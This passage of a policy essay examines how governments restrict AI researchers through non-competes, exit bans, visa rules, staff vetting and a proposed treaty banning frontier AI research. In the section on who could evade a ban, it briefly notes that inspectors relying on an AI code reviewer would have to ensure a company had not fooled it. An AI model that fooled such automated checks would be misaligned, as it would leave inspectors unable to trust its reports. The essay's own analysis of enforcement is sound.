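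Such agreements can be slow to enforce, as a dispute over high-bandwidth memory shows. A researcher left SK Hynix in July 2022 with a two-year promise not to join a competitor, and later took a job at the American company Micron. At the end of February 2024, with only about five months of the two years remaining, a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. The penalty might deter an employee, but it could be a modest cost for a company racing to develop a new product.

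### Non-competes and trade secrets

Many governments leave this kind of restriction to employers, who can use non-compete agreements. An employee who signs one promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Chinese law allows such agreements for up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, if the employer pays them during that time. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain.

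California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all employee non-competes since 1872. A state law in force since 2024 makes them void there even if the employee signed elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas judge struck down the ban before it took effect. The most important AI companies therefore operate under one of the weakest legal regimes for retaining staff, and the US government would have to override California law before it could use non-competes for national security.

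Trade-secret law applies in California, but the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids judges to block someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows, without evidence of threatened misuse. The law works best against people who copy files. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while he was building a business in China. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed and tells a new employer not to repeat them leaves much less evidence.

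These tools also depend on employers to enforce them, and employers' interests differ from the state's. A company may sue an employee who joins a nearby competitor but ignore one who becomes a professor in a rival country. A new employer abroad may also have little reason to fear an order from a court in the old employer's country.

### The right to leave

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1999 that a restriction must be proportionate, and that knowing state secrets is not by itself enough reason to stop someone from leaving.

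China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so the covenant does not fully bind China. The September regulation looks weak by the covenant's standard. "Industrial security" is a permitted reason only if it amounts to national security, and a ban with no maximum term and possibly no explanation would be hard to defend as necessary. The reported approval requirement would be even harder to defend, particularly for children. South Korea has ratified the covenant, and Taiwan, which is not a UN member, has made it part of domestic law. Their laws come closer to the standard because they mostly punish a leak or restrict a particular kind of employment, though Taiwan's travel approvals would still need justification.

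The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar restriction in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Aleksandr Bartik had worked for a Russian state design bureau that developed rockets, and had agreed in writing to protect state secrets. After he left the bureau, the authorities refused him a passport for foreign travel because of what he knew. The court found that Russia had violated his right to leave the country, which Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects in wording much like that of Article 12.

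The judges accepted that protecting national security could be a legitimate aim, but they doubted that the ban served it, because Bartik could have passed on secrets without going abroad or even meeting anybody. That reasoning is weaker for tacit knowledge than for documents. An engineer can email a blueprint from home, but would find it harder to teach a foreign team to judge a failing experiment that way. A government defending an exit ban on AI researchers could therefore argue that their presence abroad is itself the risk. It would still have to explain why a ban on foreign employment wouldn't be enough, since a week's holiday gives a researcher little time to teach anyone.

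American courts have dealt with the question through passports, which US law generally requires citizens to carry when they leave the country. The State Department refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent over his alleged communist ties, and the Supreme Court ruled for him 5–4 in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The Court said that the right to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects, and that Congress had not given the department power to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations. It did not decide whether Congress could grant that power.

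After Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and agents abroad, the State Department revoked his passport. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, the regulation that let the department revoke a passport when the holder's activities abroad were likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. A similar regulation is still in force.

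An administration could try to use Haig v. Agee to revoke the passport of an AI researcher who was about to join a Chinese military laboratory. It would have a much weaker case for doing this to everyone with a certain skill, because Agee had declared what he would do and had already begun to do it. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to limit travel for a list of people chosen for their importance to the country, like the list China reportedly keeps, and the courts would then have to decide whether that law was constitutional.

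### Whether experts stay

A perfectly enforced exit ban keeps its targets in the country, but other people can anticipate being banned later. Bloomberg warned that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad, since officials restrict people only once they have become important.

Suppose a country trains 100 future leading researchers. Without controls, 20 of them emigrate before anyone has noticed their talent, and another 15 leave after they become well known, so 65 stay. If the government bars well-known researchers from leaving, 80 stay. But if fear of the ban makes 15 more leave early, the country is back to 65. It also loses any researchers abroad who would have come home if they were sure they could leave again.

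However, people who leave early take fewer secrets with them. A 23-year-old graduate doesn't know how DeepSeek trains its models. So the same ban could protect this year's methods while leaving the country with fewer good researchers in ten years. As with chip controls, a government that expects AGI within a few years may accept that trade-off.

There is some evidence that milder restrictions push people out. Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently because legislators accidentally repealed an old ban. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than they otherwise would have. But in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that inventors also became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce such agreements, especially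 inventors whose work was most influential. Moving from Michigan to California is much easier than emigrating from China, so the study is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

East Germany is a more extreme example. About 30,000 people fled in July 1961, many because they feared that the government was about to close the border. The next month it built the Berlin Wall, which largely stopped the exodus. But the state had already lost many doctors, engineers and teachers, and it could not make those who remained work as well as they might have.

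The figures on Chinese AI researchers all predate the 2026 controls. The think tank MacroPolo looked at roughly the top fifth of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A Stanford study of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that over half had never studied or worked outside China.

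China was therefore already keeping more of its talent without exit bans, apparently because it had better jobs to offer. Fortune reports that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. The Carnegie figure also suggests that people who settle in the United States seldom return, so China loses a lot when they leave early. But companies like DeepSeek can recruit mostly at home, so China may be better able to withstand the loss of some emigrants than it was ten years ago.

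The controls also limit what Chinese researchers can learn from others. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a research school in Singapore, predicts that elite researchers may still cross borders while students, mid-career engineers and young founders move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says. China's approval system might well keep elite researchers at home too, since it targets them. A researcher who can't visit a foreign laboratory can't bring its know-how home, and a country that is behind has more to gain from such visits than the leader does.

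It is too early to say which effect is larger. The approval requirement became public in May 2026 and the regulation took effect in September, so people have had little time to change their plans. There are also no public figures on how many applications officials refuse. A fall in the number of well-known Chinese researchers travelling abroad would show only that officials are enforcing the rule. Over the next two or three years, the choices of new graduates and of Chinese researchers abroad who are considering a job at home will be better evidence of the rule's drawbacks.

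## Choosing which foreign researchers may enter and be employed

A government has far more legal power over foreigners who want to enter than over citizens who want to leave, and it can use that power to attract researchers or keep them out. The United States has a lot to lose if it uses this power badly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

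### Where leading AI researchers come from

The best-known figures come from MacroPolo's studies of authors at the NeurIPS conference, which used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 29% of the 675 people in the 2019 sample came from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. Of the Chinese group, 56% were studying or working at American institutions.

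By 2022 nearly half of the sampled authors came from China. More of them were staying in China, but American research also relied on them more than before. That year 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in 2019, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

Sheehan and Zhuang also carried out the Carnegie follow-up, in which they found that 87 of 100 Chinese researchers had stayed at American institutions. Of the other 13, ten had moved to China and three to other countries. Among the ten who moved to China, two founded startups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to start Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

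This follow-up covers people who had settled in the United States by 2019, so it can't show how many have since decided not to come. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer data from a company that identifies AI authors and inventors by their papers, datasets and models. The US net gain of such people, as a 12-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as they appear to be, the annual gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 300, in a workforce of some 220,000.

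That is a steep fall, but we can't tell from a net figure whether fewer people arrived or more left. The company also tracks only talent outside China, so its data are poorly suited to measuring movement between the United States and China, which worries American officials most.

### From student visa to green card

A foreign student who ends up at an American AI company has usually been subject to several official decisions, starting with the student visa. A consular officer can refuse anyone who seems likely to break export law, and can send an application in a sensitive field to Washington for a security check. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme similarly requires students and researchers of many nationalities to get a certificate before they can work in certain advanced fields.

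After graduating in a technical subject, the student can typically work in the United States for up to three years. The usual next step is an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Congress limits new H-1Bs to 85,000 a year, though universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap. Researchers with an outstanding record can instead apply for an O-1 visa, which has no cap. For either visa, the employer has to certify whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with the researcher.

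Permanent residence changes a researcher's position the most, because the deemed-export rule stops applying and employers generally can't insist on citizenship. Indian and Chinese applicants often wait many years for a green card because of limits on how many each country's nationals can receive. The wait keeps them under closer government control, but it also gives them a reason to take a job elsewhere.

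A security clearance, which gives someone access to classified information, normally requires citizenship. If the government classified frontier AI research, as it did with nuclear weapons research, most foreign nationals would have to stop working on it, even if officials trusted them.

Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act already lets US presidents suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court read this power broadly in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it voted five to four to uphold a ban on most travellers from several countries.

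The government has much less power over people who already live in the country. It can deport a green-card holder only on grounds set by Congress, and the person can contest the case before an immigration judge. Researchers on temporary visas are easier to remove in practice. They may have to leave if they lose their jobs, and if they travel abroad they may need a new visa to return, which lets a consular officer review their case again.

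### What employers may ask about nationality

An AI company worried about spies can't simply limit its hiring to Americans. Under US immigration law, an employer with four or more workers may not reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most recent green-card holders because of their citizenship status. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also forbids employers with at least 15 workers to discriminate by national origin.

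People on temporary visas have less protection. The law makes it easier for a company to reject all of them than to reject only those from the country it is worried about. A company can usually decline to sponsor H-1B visas at all, but if it sponsors Indian engineers and turns away equally qualified Chinese ones, it risks a claim of national-origin discrimination. Some courts also let non-citizens sue under an 1866 civil rights statute.

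Anti-discrimination law has exceptions for national security. An employer may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, and Title VII allows an employer to reject an applicant who doesn't meet a security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order. A general fear of breaking export law isn't enough. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum, whom export law treats like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025, after a change of administration, so no court decided it.

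The government can therefore issue an order that allows employers to screen staff by nationality in more cases. Without such an order, a company that does this takes a legal risk on the government's behalf.

### Chinese students and the China Initiative

In 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics to one-year visas. In May 2020 President Trump used section 212(f) to bar graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. President Biden left it in place.

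Policy has been less consistent since then. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but in August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. A student choosing where to spend five years on a doctorate can't rely on either statement.

The government also investigated researchers who had already settled. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or jobs, and several collapsed. For example, prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

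According to ICAS, a Washington think tank, a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving. Scientists who were afraid may have been more likely to respond, and many who considered leaving may never do so.

Data on actual departures show a similar pattern. ICAS reports about 900 departures from the United States in 2010, 48% of them to China, and about 2,621 in 2021, 67% of them to China. The number moving to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760. But Chinese universities improved greatly over those eleven years, and the pandemic disrupted the last two, so the China Initiative can't account for all of the rise.

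In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of political tension between the United States and China. They used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who enrolled became 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States also became 2–6% less productive, while researchers in China had no comparable decline.

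These results seem to conflict with the follow-up of 100 AI researchers, 87 of whom stayed, but the groups differ. Forty-one of the 87 worked for American companies, where pay was high and they didn't need the federal grants that got academics into trouble. The pattern also fits the finding by Flynn and colleagues that tension discouraged people from coming more than it drove out those already there.

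### The $100,000 fee

Trump imposed a much blunter restriction from 21 September 2025, requiring employers to pay $100,000 to bring in a new H-1B worker from abroad. In the proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), he mostly accuses IT outsourcing companies of replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers. The secretary of homeland security can exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, so an administration could charge most employers and still spare the AI companies it favoured.

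A frontier AI company can afford the $100,000 H-1B fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a university laboratory may not be able to, since many postdoctoral researchers earn less than that in a year. Only 85 employers had paid the fee by 15 February 2026, according to a court filing described in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. That count understates demand, because companies subject to the H-1B cap normally file new petitions from April.

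The courts disagree about whether the fee is lawful. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025 (VisaServe, *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*). In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin, in Massachusetts, struck it down nationwide in a suit by 20 states. He ruled that it was a tax Congress had never authorised and that the administration had skipped the required rulemaking (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). The White House said Trump had "clear legal authority to restrict entry of any class of aliens" (*White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee*, 2026).

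Trump extended the proclamation on 18 September 2026, and on 30 September a California judge also ruled against the government. Prokerala's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026) reports that by late October Sorokin's order still blocked the fee and appeals were pending in three circuits. If higher courts uphold Sorokin's reasoning, it may be legally easier for a president to ban a class of foreign researchers than to charge employers a fee for bringing them in.

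Meanwhile the administration is trying to create a similar fee through ordinary rulemaking. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (August 2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap. Unlike the first fee, this one would also apply to foreign students already in the country, including those with advanced American degrees, whom AI companies especially want to hire. Universities would mostly avoid it because they are exempt from the cap.

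The department expects the fee to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Issues Proposed Rule Imposing $103K Fee on Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026). That is about $103,265 for each of the 85,000 places, so the forecast seems to assume that employers will keep filling all of them. The fee will raise much less if it deters as many employers as its supporters hope.

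### Jobs that move abroad

An employer that can't bring a worker to the United States can hire that person somewhere else. Britta Glennon measured how often this happens in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). She used confidential government data on American multinationals to compare companies that visa limits affected differently. The annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt companies that relied heavily on the visas more than others. In 2007 and 2008 there were so many applications that the government held lotteries, so chance decided which companies lost workers.

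Glennon estimated that multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they lost, rising to about 0.9 for the most globalised companies. The new jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China. So the visa limit reduced the number of foreign workers in the United States, but it also moved some skilled work to China, the country American officials now most want to hold back.

Most of the companies she studied did nothing like frontier AI research, and an AI company might not want to let staff in Shanghai use its best models. It could still open an office in London or Zurich, as several have. The researchers there would still work for an American company, but under another government's laws.

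Other governments are recruiting too. On 1 October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer. Many unemployed Chinese graduates objected online. The European Union set aside €500 million for 2025–27 to attract researchers through its Choose Europe programme, and Britain announced a £54 million fund for the same purpose. This money may tempt academics worried about their grants, but it is far less than frontier companies spend on pay and compute, and AI researchers who move to Europe for a generous fellowship will still have trouble getting enough chips.

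### Vetting staff at AI companies

A government can also let foreign researchers keep their jobs but restrict what they may see. Before June 2026, US officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at all American AI companies. They left the ban out of that month's executive order after the industry objected, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. The order against Anthropic then briefly had much the same effect at that company.

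At about the same time, the White House took a milder approach in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships could include help with vetting staff, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. In Congress, Senator Jim Banks has promoted a provision that would require AI companies with government contracts to report possible insider threats, and has singled out Chinese nationals as a concern (Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*).

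Just Security proposes that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers already use to manage foreign employees' access. For most staff, the company would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Anyone using unreleased models, or testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. The few people able to copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance investigation. The company would also log what employees ask its internal models, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file.

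Under California law, if an employer hires an outside investigator to look into a candidate, the candidate has to consent and can ask for a copy of the report, which may reveal what counterintelligence officers are looking for. The government could keep the sensitive material to itself and send the company only a recommendation. But then a researcher could lose access, and perhaps a career, because of evidence that neither the researcher nor the employer has seen.

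Even good vetting produces a lot of false alarms, because spies are rare. Suppose five of 1,000 foreign researchers are passing secrets to another government, and a screening process catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag four or five spies and about 50 innocent people. If companies dismiss everyone who is flagged, they lose about eleven honest researchers for each spy. If they only stop those people from copying model weights and review their logs more closely, the mistakes do much less harm. This is a strong argument for tiered access over exclusion, though tiered access works only if companies can restrict access to their most valuable files.

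### Qian Xuesen

The United States once drove out Qian Xuesen, one of its leading rocket scientists, who had come from China in 1935 to study. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, held a security clearance during the Second World War, and went to Germany in 1945 to question captured rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

The next year the government revoked his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Qian decided to visit China. Officials searched his luggage, detained him for about two weeks and began deportation proceedings, but then stopped him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in September 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, called it "the stupidest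 thing this country ever did".

Qian became the first head of China's missile research academy in 1956. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead ten years later and launched a satellite in 1970. He had help from the Soviet Union, which supplied missiles and designs in the late 1950s, and from other scientists who had returned from the West. China would probably have built missiles without him, but later.

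Five years under restriction may well have made Qian's secrets stale, but he still knew how to choose problems, train engineers and organise a large programme. He also wrote an influential textbook, *Engineering Cybernetics*, during that time. A five-year delay would make a present-day AI researcher's knowledge of particular training methods nearly useless, but probably not their ability to run a laboratory.

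### Spies and lost talent

The argument for excluding foreign researchers is that one person can do a lot of damage. An engineer who copies a frontier model's weights could give a rival something that cost billions of dollars to develop. China's intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on an unwilling researcher through relatives at home. The danger is real, as shown by the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets.

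Nationality is still a poor way to find such people, because it misses Americans who sell secrets and using it puts many thousands of researchers who never will under suspicion. The 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced give a rough idea of the effects of broad exclusion. If the United States had turned them all away as students, it would have denied American training to the ten who later moved to China, including the founder of Moonshot. It would also have lost the 87 who stayed, many of whom would presumably have built their careers in China.

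The 87 people probably help the United States more than the ten help China, given how much of American AI research Chinese scientists do. But the count alone can't rule out the opposite, since the ten might be exceptional and the United States already has plenty of talent. The count also leaves out theft by people who never move.

Refusing a student visa protects no current secrets, because the applicant doesn't know any yet. Dismissing an employee who has spent three years training frontier models stops further leaks, but that person may then take everything they remember to a competitor, as happened with Qian. Unless a government has evidence of spying, it will usually do better to limit the access of an employee it is worried about and offer that person a good reason to stay.

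The timing of AGI matters here, as it does for chip controls and exit bans. An American doctorate often takes five years or more, so today's student visas will hardly affect who builds AGI if it arrives sooner.

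## Banning a line of research

Exit bans and visa rules affect where researchers work and for whom. A government that wants nobody to make AI more capable has to forbid the research itself. No government has done this. The most detailed proposal for such a ban is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction.

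### What the draft treaty would forbid

Article VIII restricts research that would bring AI materially closer to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over many separate sites, or to evade the treaty's compute thresholds
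- better ways to manufacture AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The article also applies outside machine learning, so officials could restrict research that imitates the brain's wiring if it seemed likely to produce superintelligence.

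An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and opened it to international review. Each member state would have to prevent banned research at home, and could not support it anywhere by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The rules cover so many kinds of support because people can divide a project among countries. A company in one country might employ somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government would be responsible for stopping its part.

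Under Article IX, each country would need an enforcement agency that knows the researchers working near the boundary, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The agency would also need a secure way for people to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. The draft leaves the penalties to each country, provided they are harsh enough to deter. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

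Governments would also have to convince each other that they were enforcing the ban. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do closely related work, and officials from the researcher's home country could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. An engineer at OpenAI might therefore have to explain a project to a Chinese official who knew enough to recognise a breakthrough and could take the idea home. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

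Article X protects whistleblowers. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or confine someone for reporting a violation in good faith, and confidentiality agreements would not bind that person. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and arrange safe travel. China would have to change its practice considerably, since some of its AI experts now need approval to leave the country.

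*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

### Why limit research as well as compute

The draft treaty restricts research because its cap on training compute would weaken as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, it would fall by a factor of 100 in less than fourteen months, which is the gap between the treaty's two thresholds.

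Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need very little compute. They think much more efficient methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than language models do.

A ban on further research into distributed training, which spreads a training run across many small clusters, may already be too late. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a simulation by Robi Rahman, who found that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP this way with less than $4 billion of hardware, without any cluster being large enough to require monitoring. A government or a large company could afford that. If Rahman is right, the ban would stop the technique from getting cheaper, but inspectors would still have to find the people using it.

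On the other hand, a ban could achieve a lot even if it didn't stop everyone. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw, though he calls this figure speculative. The table shows the possible effect of such a drop, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability would fall 3-fold a year without a ban.

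| Research effort that continues | Years for a 100-fold fall, if progress is proportional to effort | Years for a 100-fold fall, if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 42 | 13 |
| 1% | 420 | 42 |

The square root accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so losing 90% of them slows progress by only about two-thirds. A ban that some researchers break could still gain a decade or more. Real progress is less smooth, and one lawbreaker with a very good idea could make the table worthless. The calculation also assumes that people do the research.

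### Who could evade a ban

Known AI companies would be the easiest to check because they have offices, payrolls and declared chips. Inspectors could work there full-time, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could review a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and hadn't found a way to fool the AI system.

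Scher also proposes that inspectors check training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody knew before the ban. Someone who found a better method using a few hidden chips would probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors might catch them there.

Small groups are much harder to find. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A theorist working on paper would leave even less evidence. Unless they found a new approach that needs little compute, such researchers would probably make slow progress because they couldn't test their ideas at scale.

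Scher worries most about a state with secret data centres. He and his colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice most large projects. However, the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly ran a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it but learned its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. That treaty had no routine inspections, so the draft would probably do better. Still, the case suggests that a big secret project can last for years and that a single insider can expose it.

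The disappearance of experts from public life can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. If a ban stopped everyone from publishing AI research, a lack of publications would no longer be evidence of a secret project. Tracking where researchers work might partly make up for this. Barnett argues that so few people can advance the frontier of AI that a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them unnoticed. It could train unknown graduates instead, but that would take years.

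If one country suspected another of breaking the treaty, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse such inspections, but according to Scher, no country has ever requested one.

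Scher is still unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban. He sees whistleblowers and ordinary espionage as the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks as the best way to monitor declared organisations. Governments could probably stop companies and universities from openly improving frontier models, but they would find it much harder to prove to each other that they had no secret programmes.

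### A translation project in 2017

In 2017 a team at Google designed the transformer while trying to improve machine translation. By Barnett's count, the team used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the models in its paper, or 1/250 of what the draft treaty would allow without approval.

It isn't clear whether Article VIII would have allowed this project. Translation is an application, and the draft encourages research on applications. But the resulting design, the transformer, did more for general-purpose AI than almost any other invention of the decade. There were some signs of this at the time, since the team also tested the design on grammatical analysis and proposed using it for images and sound. A ban on every new design for learning from sequences would have stopped the transformer, but also much harmless work on translation and speech recognition.

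As a compromise, an official could put the project in the controlled category, letting it go ahead under monitoring but banning further work if the design proved useful for other tasks. The team would then have to keep the best idea of their careers secret. This might work if only eight people knew the method, but not if they had already posted their code. Scher therefore suggests that researchers in sensitive areas register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing, though he admits that nobody can reliably predict the effects of research. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he also acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

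Training data causes a similar problem. Much of the recent progress in AI came from better data, so a ban that ignored data would leave a large gap. Scher considers limiting how much AI-generated text developers may use, or which subjects the data may cover. Under such a rule, writing 10,000 worked mathematics problems could be restricted research if the author meant them for a model, but legal if they were for a school textbook.

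### Information that is secret from birth

American law already treats one kind of knowledge as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define it as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. New information on these subjects counts as classified until an official decides otherwise. Under this "born secret" doctrine, as lawyers call it, a bomb design that a physicist worked out at home, without seeing any government document, would be classified.

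In practice, officials use this power cautiously. Basic science, including mathematics, physics and engineering, is generally unclassified, according to the eCFR. Officials must consider whether the information is already widely known and whether publishing it would benefit the public, and they may not classify it if they have significant doubts. Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and the department must announce that it has done so.

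The Department of Energy (2001) made such an announcement about SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company had been developing since 1992. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) described this as the first use of the power in over twenty years. Secrecy News later reported in a correction that an official had recalled at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology.

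Congress would have to pass a new law to apply the doctrine to AI. That law would also have to drop the presumption in favour of basic science, because most AI research is mathematics and engineering. The US government would also start from a weaker position than in 1946, when it already held most of the important nuclear secrets, because researchers around the world have been publishing AI methods for decades.

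The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers more than nuclear technology. If officials think publishing a patent application would harm national security, they can withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2016). A secrecy order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it (PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*). At the end of September 2018, 5,792 orders were in force, according to FAS. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion, gives a more recent count of 6,543.

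Most secrecy orders concern inventions that the government helped to develop. In the 2025 fiscal year, only 18 new orders applied to inventors with no government connection. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that only about 50 of the 600,000 patent applications filed each year result in a secrecy order. But officials have used the orders against civilian computer science. Scher and colleagues note that hundreds of them have covered cryptography over the decades.

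Secrecy orders would do little to stop AI research, because they affect only people who apply for a patent. A company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead. A researcher who wants everyone to have the method can put it online before filing.

### Stopping publication

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to forbid publication in advance, which courts call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

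The government had more success eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and relied on public documents and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and then issued an injunction, finding that publication threatened "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the United States".

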